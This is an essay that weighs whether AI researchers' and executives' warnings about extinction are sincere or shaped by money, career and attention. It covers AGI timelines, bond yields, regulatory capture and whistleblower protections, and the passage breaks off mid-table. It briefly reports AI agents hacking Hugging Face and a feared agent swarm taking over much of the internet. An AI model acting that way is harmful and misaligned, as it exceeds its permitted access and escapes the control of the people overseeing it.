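Leaving is much stronger evidence about a researcher's sincerity than staying. If 10% of sincere researchers would resign in protest, and only 1% of insincere ones would resign for attention or some other reason, a resignation would raise an observer's estimate that the researcher is sincere from 50% to 91%. Coxon's departure can therefore be good evidence that he meant what he said, even if the fact that his colleagues stayed is not good evidence of insincerity.

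Someone who stays at a lab because of a settled view about rivals will probably stay next year for the same reason, so later years add little evidence about whether they believe the forecast unless the facts have changed. A critic might instead treat each year as a fresh decision to stay. On that assumption, if a tenth of believers left each year, only 35% would remain after ten years, and a researcher's decade at a lab would be strong evidence against their sincerity.

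Other conduct is more informative, because people who didn't believe the forecast would have little reason for it. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, won the Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced at the winners' press conference that he was joining OpenAI. *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI* (Cohen, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reports that he had already written a paper classifying the ways AI might kill everyone and moved away from his main fields of research. He had also stopped taking graduate students who weren't engaging with AI, because he couldn't be sure that mathematics had a future. Nichols (2026), in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*, reports that he considers AI safety the most important issue of our time and an AI lab the best place to work on it.

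Tsimerman changed his research, his approach to students and his employer in ways that his stated beliefs would predict. A critic who applied the data center argument to him would still count the OpenAI job against him, and money or curiosity could explain why he took it. But neither explains his rule about students, which he adopted while he was still a professor.

### Mathematicians who expect AI to overtake them

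In Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, Tsimerman said that AI would "very shortly" become robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians now do. The reporter spoke to more than 20 mathematicians at their international congress in Philadelphia that July. Two months earlier, an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's famous conjecture about distances between points. In July, a mathematician at Anthropic announced that Claude had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Both problems had been open for decades. Many of those interviewed were still optimistic about their own work, at least in the near future.

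Some of this optimism comes from expecting less of AI. Yu Deng, another of the year's Fields medallists, thinks that AI will handle technical details while people supply new theories, and that mathematicians will keep redefining what counts as a detail. Because he doesn't expect to be overtaken, his decision to continue isn't evidence of how people who do expect it behave. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto is a better test. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) recounts that he bet in March 2025 that AI would not be able to write papers as good as that year's best, at a cost comparable to that of human experts, by 2030. He gave odds of 3 to 1, which made sense only if he was at least 75% confident, but by February 2026 he expected to lose.

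Litt also explains why mathematicians would carry on in a far more extreme case. He imagines a library that holds a proof of every theorem, with excellent guides who can find and explain any of them. He writes that mathematicians there would be "unbelievably excited" and would start asking questions and work until they understood the answers. Their job would be far from done, because its purpose is understanding.

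*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) presents a declaration by 25 Fields medallists, including Tao, that makes the same point about purpose. They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and object that AI companies treat it as the goal. More than 7,000 people had signed the declaration by September 18 (Proofs and Prompts, *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"*, 2026).

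The idea that proving theorems was never the point of mathematics is much older than machines that are good at it, although it is a little convenient for mathematicians to adopt it now. William Thurston, a Fields medallist, argued in 1994 that mathematicians are really finding ways for people to understand mathematics. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, maintains that the profession had been rewarding theorems as if they were its product long before anyone trained a model, which would explain why the change of emphasis looks sudden.

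Not every mathematician shares this view of the subject. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum from people who want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, to people who want understanding and use problems to get it. He didn't want to tell a large share of mathematicians, including himself, that their temperament was wrong. Tsimerman is near the problem-solving end. According to *新晋菲尔兹奖得主，当天宣布加入OpenAI* (2026), by the Chinese technology site 量子位, he wrote in a post that he spends nearly all his time solving problems. If someone proved the general form of the Zilber–Pink conjecture, his main research area would disappear.

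People with the same forecast can therefore reasonably do different things. Someone who mainly wants to solve open problems loses their reason to work once AI solves them faster, while someone who wants to understand the answers may have more to do than before. Tsimerman's move fits this pattern, but Gowers is a less clear case. His group in Cambridge has tried to get computers to prove theorems by studying how people do it. He says the success of language models has removed one of the group's main motivations, but he still finds the project interesting and valuable as an intellectual exercise.

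The appeal to understanding has a weakness, because mathematicians rely on one another to understand mathematics. Early in his career, Thurston proved theorems about foliations, a branch of geometry, so quickly and explained them so poorly that other mathematicians abandoned the area. Gowers fears that AI could do this to nearly all of mathematics, leaving a literature that no community of experts understands. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied to the medallists that groups of people could learn to interpret AI proofs, as they already do with human proofs too long for one person to absorb. If Gowers is right, a mathematician who continues for the sake of understanding needs colleagues and students who continue too.

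Researchers also have more ordinary reasons to keep working. A professor still draws a salary and has students to supervise, and Deng expects mathematics to remain enjoyable however people come to study it. Someone can keep working for these reasons and still believe that AI will be better at mathematics than they are, just as millions of people play chess against much better opponents.

### What can be finished first

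Even someone who gains nothing from work that AI overtakes may have time to finish it, because a forecast of AGI is a spread of possible dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives recent figures from LEAP, a panel that it surveys regularly. In April and May 2026, it asked for the chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that meets two conditions:

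- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

The median expert gave it an 80% chance of happening. Assuming it does happen, the median expert put the chance at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures gives a rough overall chance of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, or about 2% a year between those dates.

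Many people in AI expect AGI much sooner. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a constant 7% chance each year that it arrives. The chance that it arrives within ten years is 1 − 0.93^10, or about 52%. But the chance that a three-year project finishes first is 0.93^3, or about 80%.

| Length of the work | Chance of finishing before AGI at 7% a year | At 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 80% | 94% |
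| 5 years | 70% | 90% |
| 10 years | 48% | 82% |
| 30 years | 11% | 55% |

At 7% a year, this researcher should expect AI to cut short a thirty-year career but should still start the next project. An observer who sees only that the researcher has started the project can't tell which column the researcher believes.

The experts' dates may well be too late. In another wave of the survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A model reached 33% on one version of the test soon after the survey closed in December 2025. That version had only 15 problems, but the institute had found similar underestimates on three earlier benchmarks. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert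 expected that by December the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

AI could also overtake a particular field well before it meets LEAP's definition of AGI, which covers every non-physical occupation. A mathematician might reasonably accept the experts' date for AGI and still expect AI to overtake them within a few years.

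### Whether to start a doctorate

A doctorate is a longer commitment than most new research projects. *Why you shouldn't do a PhD*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the usual length as three to seven years and suggests that people who mainly want skills or credibility consider direct work instead, especially if they expect AGI soon. Jad Tarifi, a former Google AI leader who founded Integral AI, goes further and says doctoral students will be "throwing away" years of their lives because AI is advancing so quickly (Fore, 2026, *Ex–Google exec says degrees in law and medicine are a waste*).

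Others encourage students to go ahead. In *Letter to a PhD student*, Bessis tells a worried student not to let talk of AGI distract them. He argues that doctoral students often feel like impostors, so they underestimate their abilities and see AI as a threat when they may be better placed than their supervisors to benefit from it. In Azimuth's *Interview with Micah Zarin* (2026), the mathematical physicist John Baez was surprised by a student's fear that AI would make a career in mathematics pointless. He suggested doing mathematics with AI's help and keeping up with new developments.

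A student can believe that AI will probably overtake her field and still be right to start a doctorate. Suppose the doctorate is worth 10 points to her if research careers still exist when she finishes, and 3 if AI has overtaken her field by then, because she will have enjoyed the work and received a stipend. The job she would otherwise take is worth 5 either way. The doctorate is the better choice if the chance that research careers survive is above 2 in 7, or about 29%. If she would hate the work and wanted only the career, the doctorate would be worth nothing in the bad case, and the chance would have to be above 50%.

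She can also leave early if AI improves faster than she expects. That makes starting less risky, and makes her enrollment even weaker evidence of what she believes.

Short timelines can also make some work more valuable. Research on controlling AI is useful only if someone does it before the dangerous systems arrive. In the talk *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, Sohl-Dickstein (2025), a research scientist at Anthropic, urged young scientists to take AI's effects seriously when planning their careers, and said in the slides that they had "immense leverage" over the outcome. For someone who accepts this, the forecast is a reason to change subjects and work harder. To test whether a scientist believes in short timelines, observers should therefore look for a change in the kind of work the scientist does.

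Ken Ono, a number theorist for around thirty years, made such a change. According to Physics Today's *Ken Ono feared AI. Now he trains it*, he now works for an AI company for a salary similar to his at the University of Virginia. He also has shares in the company, so his move is weaker evidence that he believes the forecast than it would be without them.

### Saving for a future that may not come

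Retirement saving looks like a clearer test of belief than continuing to work, because people save privately and for their own benefit. Someone certain that everyone will be dead by 2036 has no use for a pension that starts in 2055.

At the probabilities researchers give, however, saving for retirement is only weak evidence that they don't believe the forecast. Suppose a 35-year-old can invest $1,000 for thirty years at 5% a year after inflation, which would grow to about $4,320. If the risk of extinction is 10% per decade, the chance that anyone is alive to spend the money is 0.9^3, or 73%, which lowers its expected value to about $3,150. That is equivalent to a safe return of 3.9% a year, and many people would still save at that rate, especially if an employer added to their contributions. If the risk were 50% per decade, the expected value would fall to $540, and saving for old age would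 make little sense. A researcher with no pension savings might therefore be extremely pessimistic, but many who accept Hubinger's estimate would still have reason to save.

The test also assumes that believers expect disaster. Someone who expects AI to make everyone rich might stop saving because they won't need the money, but someone who expects wealth to bring a strategic advantage might save more. In a model by Maresca (2025), an economist at New York University, households that expect transformative AI accept lower returns on their investments because accumulating wealth gives them that advantage.

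### What interest rates reveal about investors

In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied the idea of judging belief by conduct to the whole economy. They argued that if investors expected transformative AI, real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would be high, whether investors expected AI to enrich people or to kill them. People who expect to be much richer want to borrow against their future income, and people who expect to die have little reason to save. In both cases lenders become scarce, and borrowers have to offer them higher interest.

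A standard approximation in economics shows why the two futures have the same effect:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + (γ × expected growth) + yearly chance of extinction

Impatience is how much people prefer spending now to spending later, and γ is how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to them as they get richer. If impatience is 1%, γ is 1, growth is 2% and there is no risk of extinction, the interest rate is 3%. If expected growth rises to 10%, the rate rises to 11%. If growth stays at 2% but the chance of extinction rises to 7% a year, the rate rises to 10%. The full formula also subtracts an amount for uncertainty, because people save more when they are unsure about the future.

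Real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low when the three economists wrote. They thought this meant either that transformative AI was unlikely in the next few decades or that markets were badly underestimating it. The first explanation relies on the efficient market hypothesis, the "EMH" of the title, which holds that prices already reflect what investors know.

Critics replied that nobody profits from correcting this price. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* points out that a bet on short timelines ties up an investor's money until the investor is either dead or too rich for it to matter. An investor who expects AGI soon will spend more instead, and one person's spending hardly affects interest rates. A reader commenting on Chow and colleagues' *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* added that no financial analyst will be paid to find out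 whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%. These are good reasons to doubt that a few well-informed investors could set interest rates. They matter less if ordinary savers come to expect transformative AI, because rates would move if millions of people each saved a little less.

Later data pose a different problem for the argument. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026), Andrews and Farboodi examined US government bond yields around 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. On the simple theory, news that AI is advancing quickly should raise long-term yields. They found that yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

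Yields could have fallen at those times for unrelated reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi compared the releases with randomly chosen dates and with other economic events. They also sorted the releases by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their date for AGI earlier or later. Yields fell mainly around the releases that moved it earlier. This suggests that investors respond to news about AI progress, including when they price bonds with no direct connection to AI companies.

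The investors' beliefs are much less clear. With γ set at 2, the standard model can explain the average decline by a fall of 0.049 percentage points in expected yearly growth, or by a fall of 0.098 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, either human extinction or unlimited abundance. Both would be odd conclusions to draw from an impressive new AI model.

Falling bond yields need not mean that investors expect less growth, according to The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, written with the economists Howard Kung and James Paron. As Andrews and Farboodi summarize the idea, good news about AI improves the government's finances and so makes its bonds safer. In a newer model by Maresca, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), households have different fortunes, and the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero even as growth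 rises from 2% to 11% a year. His 2025 model had predicted strong upward pressure on rates. Since changing the assumptions can reverse the prediction, a low interest rate can't show that investors dismiss transformative AI.

Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) further complicated the evidence. As Andrews and Farboodi report, yields fell around the release of closed models and rose around the release of models that anyone could download. Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates when he recorded the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) in March.

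Bond prices can show only what investors believe. Frontier labs employ far too few people to move the price of US government debt, so low interest rates are no evidence that Hubinger is insincere. At most, they could show that people with a lot of money at stake disagree with him.

### Belief without feeling

A researcher may sincerely believe the forecast and still be unmoved by the danger. Many smokers accept the statistics on lung cancer and keep smoking. People who know they will die put off writing a will for decades. They sincerely believe these things and would correct anyone who denied them, but the beliefs have little effect on their feelings or habits. Extinction is especially easy to believe in this way because nobody has experienced it and the office looks the same every day.

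Observers can sometimes distinguish someone who believes a warning without feeling it from someone who is insincere. A liar gains nothing by repeating the warning in private or acting on it in decisions the public will never hear about. Someone who believes it without feeling it will probably do both, at least when making a deliberate choice, but may otherwise live as if nothing were wrong. The warning Hubinger wrote for his colleagues in 2025 and Tsimerman's rule about students are evidence against lying, but they don't show how either man feels.

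Goedecke can't fault the case for alarm, but he doesn't quite believe its conclusion. He has followed the debate for his entire adult life and thinks the behavior of current AI agents seems to vindicate many of the early worries. Still, he finds the prospect of extinction "too silly to credit", and holds that when a strong intuition conflicts with a convincing-sounding argument, one should pick the intuition.

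Some researchers who give a p(doom) may, without realizing it, be reporting a number they derived from an argument while still expecting to grow old. An interviewer could test this by asking the same person, on different days, for their p(doom) and their chance of being alive in 2040. If a healthy 30-year-old answered 30% and 98%, and both figures covered the same years, at least one answer could not reflect what that person expects.

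Outsiders deciding how to respond to a researcher's warning need to know whether the researcher is lying or believes the forecast but doesn't feel it emotionally. An insincere estimate is worthless to them, but a sincere one still reflects whatever the researcher knows about the technology, and the researcher's calm is no reason to discount it. Still, a belief should affect some decisions. If a researcher puts the risk at 10% but can't name one decision, at work or at home, that they would make differently at 0.1%, other people have little reason to take the 10% literally.

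## The case that money, career and attention shape what researchers say

Researchers can be sincere about AI's risks and still be biased, because people often come to believe what pays, flatters or comforts them. A researcher whose shares, job and reputation depend on AI has plenty of reason to do so. Critics of the frontier labs think these incentives explain the talk of extinction, while some former employees think they mostly keep people quiet.

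### How a warning could work as an advertisement

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain and now runs a company that teaches people to use AI, described the incentives for raising alarm about AI in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*. Companies can use fear to persuade governments to regulate their competitors, or to impress investors, who may conclude that a technology able to destroy the world must be worth a lot. Alarming forecasts easily attract attention, and they let a speaker play the savior whose own product is safe. Lobbying for new rules can also benefit businesses that help AI companies comply with them.

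Ng has watched people begin with mild statements, receive attention or praise, and become more alarmist over time. This doesn't require them to lie. Once they have taken a public position, they feel obliged to stick to it, which psychologists call commitment and consistency bias.

After Coxon resigned, several writers again argued that warnings about AI serve as marketing. Coxon had written that the warnings were not a marketing stunt. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, replied that a warning can be both true and an advertisement, "intentional or not". Investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, and they will get it back only if people use the technology everywhere. A machine that could end civilization also sounds capable of routine work such as answering email. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*,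 likewise argues that such stories generate press and impress investors. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour calls such warnings "criti-hype", the scholar Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it, though he doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith.

The argument is most persuasive when it relies on a *selection effect*, a pattern caused by who gets into a group, and doesn't assume that anyone planned the result. Imagine 100 people trying to start AI companies. Half believe that AI will become powerful enough to be dangerous, and the rest expect a useful but ordinary product. If investors back 40% of the believers and 10% of the others, 20 of the 25 funded founders will be believers. None of them changed their mind to please an investor, but anyone who listens only to funded founders will greatly overestimate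 how common this view is among informed people.

These incentives explain claims that AI will be powerful better than they explain warnings that it will be dangerous. A company can advertise its AI's power by promising to cure cancer, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was boasting of a $30 trillion market as it prepared to sell shares. A warning about extinction also suggests that the product may stop obeying its owner, which few customers want to hear.

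Seymour also thinks the danger is imaginary, because a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. Whether he is right doesn't depend on whether the people giving the warnings are selfless or greedy. Ng concedes that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and says he prefers to argue about what a policy would do.

### Rules that burden rivals

*Regulatory capture* happens when an industry or its biggest companies shape regulation to serve their own interests. Fixed compliance costs make this tempting for large companies. A rule that costs every developer $50 million a year takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $100 million. The larger company might gain more from losing a competitor than it spends on compliance. Ng worries especially about developers who give their models away, since they may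 have little revenue to spend on compliance.

Karpf applies the argument to Amodei's plan for slowing AI development. He believes Amodei is sincere, but says Amodei puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern, because he wasn't worried enough to delay going public. Anthropic was ahead of its rivals when Amodei proposed the slowdown, and it already does the testing and auditing he wants governments to require. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant this as reassurance, but a rival in second place could read it as a proposal to keep Anthropic in the lead.

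Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, suspects that the labs want a different legal favor. "They're asking to be relieved of the laws we do have," he told CBS, without naming the laws (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). The charge has some basis, because Amodei wants government support for kinds of coordination between companies that he calls "legally challenging". But companies that really wanted to slow down together would need the same permission.

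Safety rules can also hurt the companies that ask for them. Limits on how fast capabilities grow would most constrain the labs at the frontier. In 2024, Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. They would have had little reason to oppose it if they had expected it to protect them from competition.

A company also can't control what lawmakers do with its employees' warnings. Two days after Coxon resigned, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) relayed a report that senators from both parties were working on an AI safety bill largely because of him. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) says he thinks a corporate plot along these lines would be "incredibly dumb". That doesn't fully answer Karpf,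 who alleges no plot. A sincere executive can still prefer the safety measures that cost his own company least. Critics can check for this by asking who would pay for each proposal.

### Which way each stake pushes

Most personal stakes give a researcher some reason to stress the danger and some reason to play it down.

| Stake | Reason to stress danger | Reason to play it down |
|---|---|---|
| Company shares | A dangerous product sounds powerful, which may attract investors | Danger invites regulation and may frighten customers |
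| Rules that burden rivals | Alarm helps justify rules that a leading lab can afford | The same rules may delay the lab's own models |
| Grants and standing in safety organizations | Funders and colleagues value work on large risks | Criticizing the labs can cost a researcher jobs, access and allies |
| Attention | Alarming forecasts spread widely | A famous person who dismisses the fears also makes headlines |
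| Attachment to one's life's work | Danger makes the work seem historic | It is painful to believe that one's work could kill everyone |

A safety researcher could be under pressure both to call AI very dangerous and to avoid blaming anyone in particular for the danger. An organization that exists to prevent an AI catastrophe would lose its purpose if the risk turned out to be negligible, so its staff have a reason to think the risk is large. But many of them also hoped to work with the labs. *What just happened?*, an essay by someone who knows the safety community well, describes a long-standing unwillingness to criticize AGI companies that lasted until recently.

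Attachment to one's work can also shape which kind of risk a person believes in. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic chief Amodei recalls that he entered AI in 2014 hoping to speed up medical research, and soon faced the question of whether to work in the field at all. He argues that the risk depends heavily on the choices of those who build and govern AI, and rejects the idea that building it is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. This may well be true, but it is also about the most comfortable view for someone who is worried about AI and builds it, because it makes his work part of the remedy. The hope of living to benefit from AGI could have a similar influence.

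Because the pressures run both ways, a critic can find a motive for whatever someone says. If Amodei warns of disaster, the critic can call it advertising, and if he stops, the critic can say he is trying to reassure regulators. A theory that predicts alarm and reassurance equally well is not supported by either. To test the theory, critics have to say in advance which way they expect a motive to push people. Someone who thinks owning shares leads people to exaggerate the risks should predict that employees with shares will give higher estimates than equally knowledgeable people without them. If the estimates turn out lower, the critic can't then explain them by saying that shareholders fear regulation.

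The fact that an executive sells AI explains little about what he says about its risks without more detail. Huang and Amodei both run companies whose value depends on demand for AI, yet Amodei puts the chance that things go really badly at 25%, while Huang told CBS there was a "0% chance" that the world would end in 2030. Nvidia's incentive is easier to state in advance than Anthropic's, because a slowdown in AI development would probably reduce its chip sales. Huang's reassurance therefore fits his financial interest at least as well as Amodei's warnings fit his.

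The size of a stake matters too. If an engineer has $2 million in shares and her post about extinction moves the company's value by 0.01%, she gains or loses $200, and she will probably care more about what her colleagues think of the post. A founder with $15 billion in shares would gain or lose $1.5 million from the same movement. If the engineer's job is to decide whether a new model is safe to release, and a delay would take 5% off the share price, delaying it could cost her $100,000. Money is more likely to influence a decision like this than to influence a social media post.

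### Lying, selective emphasis and motivated reasoning

"Bias" can refer to lying, selective emphasis or motivated reasoning. Someone who lies says what they don't believe. Someone who uses selective emphasis says only true things, but picks the ones that help them. In motivated reasoning, the person comes to believe what is convenient, usually by checking unwelcome evidence more carefully than welcome evidence.

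A safety evaluator could do great harm through motivated reasoning without lying. Suppose a dangerous model has a 30% chance of passing her test by luck each time she runs it. If she retests the model once whenever it fails, because she sincerely suspects a mistake, its chance of getting through rises to 51% (1 − 0.7²). She could avoid this bias by also retesting when the model passes, but people are less inclined to double-check a result that makes them richer.

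Outsiders need different evidence to detect lying, selective emphasis and motivated reasoning. A liar's private messages will contradict the public statements. Someone who uses selective emphasis doesn't hold different beliefs in private, but may talk about extinction to senators and growth to investors. Motivated reasoning is the hardest to detect, because motivated reasoners say the same thing in public and in private. Hubinger's 2025 memo to his colleagues is evidence against lying, but almost none against motivated reasoning.

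Few of the more careful critics say that people who warn about AI are lying. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, and worry that talking about it distracts governments from surveillance, disinformation and other present harms. They still think most of the researchers who raise the alarm are sincere. One of the four, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, is a vice president at Google, so a suspicious reader could find a motive for their essay too. Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the AI industry, thinks fears of extinction by 2030 are absurd, but in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he welcomed Coxon's thread for helping to show what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think. Among the executives, Karpf believes Amodei but not Altman or Musk.

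### A worry older than the companies

The history doesn't support the claim in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Ball, 2026) that the AI industry has imposed the extinction story on the public. David Krueger, an AI researcher who has worked on these risks since before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, told Canadian members of parliament that the idea of a corporate PR stunt was "demonstrably false", because the concerns go back decades (openparliament.ca). In 1965, for example, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote about a machine that could design better machines, and about whether people could keep it under control.

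Individual executives also have fairly long records on AI risk. Alexander points to a 62-page transcript from October 2013 in which Amodei discussed the risks of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others. OpenAI and Anthropic did not yet exist, and Amodei had no job in technology. In a 2017 interview, when he worked at OpenAI, he said that he mainly worked on safety and hoped AI organizations could be made to cooperate. He hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that a coalition of labs might prevent a catastrophic arms race. Hedley recalled that the company's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

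These documents make it very unlikely that Amodei invented the worry to sell shares. They don't show whether he now emphasizes it at convenient moments, or whether running a company has changed his opinion of how to handle the danger. An old belief can become profitable, and if investors prefer founders who think AI will be enormously powerful, it could even be the reason its holder succeeded.

Krueger accepts that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products, and he lists "the desire to make tons of money" among their reasons for building AI. But he thinks they are mainly desperate. He says they see that they are a few years from building something that scares them, and they want someone to step in and defuse the race.

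Alexander adds that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. His examples include Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. He says neither is affiliated with a major AI company, though Hinton worked at Google until 2023, when he resigned to speak about the danger. LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. Leaving a company removes the pressure of a salary, but critics can still point to attention and standing as motives.

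### What executives have said, up to 2026

For years, most leaders of the largest technology companies played down fears about AI, with Musk the main exception. If extinction talk were simply good for business, they should have joined in early. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016. Jeff Bezos of Amazon said in 2018 that such fears were overhyped, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI arriving.

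Defenders of the marketing argument can reply that Amazon and Microsoft already had profitable businesses and didn't need to excite anyone. If so, leaders of young labs should have talked more about danger as they sought more money. But Altman became less alarming as OpenAI grew. In 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By November 2023 he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and his September 2024 essay on the coming age of AI did not mention extinction. Amodei also published a long essay about AI's benefits in October 2024, partly because people thought of him as a "doomer".

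In 2026 the pattern reversed. Amodei warned in a January essay that superhuman AI posed a "real danger" of civilization-scale damage (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). A writer for Quartz thought the essay also read as a positioning statement for his company. In September he called for a slowdown, although he still thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that leaders of some other large AI companies, including Altman and Musk, backed him within two days. Hong notes that Altman had previously argued that regulation would hinder AI companies.

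Huang is now the best-known dissenter. He accepts that AI raises legitimate safety concerns, but wants companies to treat them as engineering problems and to go "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should". He called predictions of doom irresponsible and said the people making them must have ulterior reasons, though he admitted he didn't know what those were.

Critics can attribute the reversal to financial interest, since OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei instead cites new evidence. He says AI began to speed up its own development around the summer, and that he was alarmed when OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face in July. He fears a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. This evidence appeared in the same few months that the companies were preparing the share sales, so the timing fits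 both explanations.

Executives' future statements will be better evidence of whether their warnings are marketing. The argument that they are will look much stronger if the warnings fade once insiders have sold their shares, without any progress in controlling the models, and weaker if the warnings continue when they are plainly costing the companies money. It is too early to tell, because Anthropic's shares began trading only in November, the same month Amodei published his second essay and proposed principles for AI legislation.

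### How stakes keep people quiet

The clearest evidence that money has influenced what researchers say publicly comes from the non-disparagement agreements OpenAI used until 2024. The company asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign with nearly $2 million at stake. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) report in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and that the law would have given him little protection.

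His refusal was a *statement against interest*, meaning a claim that goes against the speaker's interests and is therefore harder to explain by self-interest. Unlike Coxon, he was risking shares he had already earned. He couldn't have counted on OpenAI's retreat when he decided, so it doesn't weaken the evidence.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the signers objected that sweeping confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking openly about the dangers. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because they mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, and the risks the signers feared were not yet illegal.

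Under agreements of this kind, a former employee can usually say that AI might kill everyone, since that disparages no company, but she can't safely say that her employer skipped a test in March. The public therefore hears many general warnings and few of the details needed to check them. Coxon offered no such details, and other former employees who have them may have signed away the right to share them.

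People who stay also have reasons to keep quiet. Sayidali and her co-authors describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and her former colleagues can't be sure either, so a cautious employee might keep quiet to protect her job.

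Congress has been considering a remedy since May 2025, when Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with two other Republicans and three Democrats, MeriTalk reported. It would protect AI workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Legisletter's summary of the bill, *S. 1792*, says workers could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss. If the company retaliated, they could win back their job and twice their lost pay. On that description, the bill would probably not cover a post on X like Coxon's.

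The bill was still in committee in June 2026, though 22 organizations had written in support of it, according to Senator Chuck Grassley's office. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress has to pass. A broader draft law, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions. Congress had enacted none of these by late August.

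California already protects some AI whistleblowers through SB 53, but only when the danger could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An engineer who thinks a model might help someone poison 20 people would not meet that threshold, but she would have a good case under Grassley's wording if her evidence were specific.

### Whether to pay risk evaluators in cash

Whistleblower laws help people who have already decided to speak, but Adam Scholl wants to remove a reason for not noticing the problem in the first place. In *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, he argued against paying the people who judge whether a model is safe to release in shares, which are part of the pay of nearly all staff at AI companies. The shares will probably lose value if the company stops releasing models, so these evaluators stand to lose huge sums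 by raising the alarm.

A commenter who had once made a similar proposal raised the strongest objection to it, which is that colleagues may take an evaluator more seriously if she owns shares and raises the alarm anyway, at her own expense. Scholl answered that a company should act on the estimate itself, ideally under rules it set in advance, regardless of how loyal the evaluator seems or what the warning cost her. The commenter agreed but doubted that real companies work this way, and still favored cash.

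The objection has something to it, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that one new model in ten is dangerous, and that evaluators who own shares raise fewer alarms of every kind:

| | Paid in cash | Paid partly in shares |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that cause an alarm | 90% | 50% |
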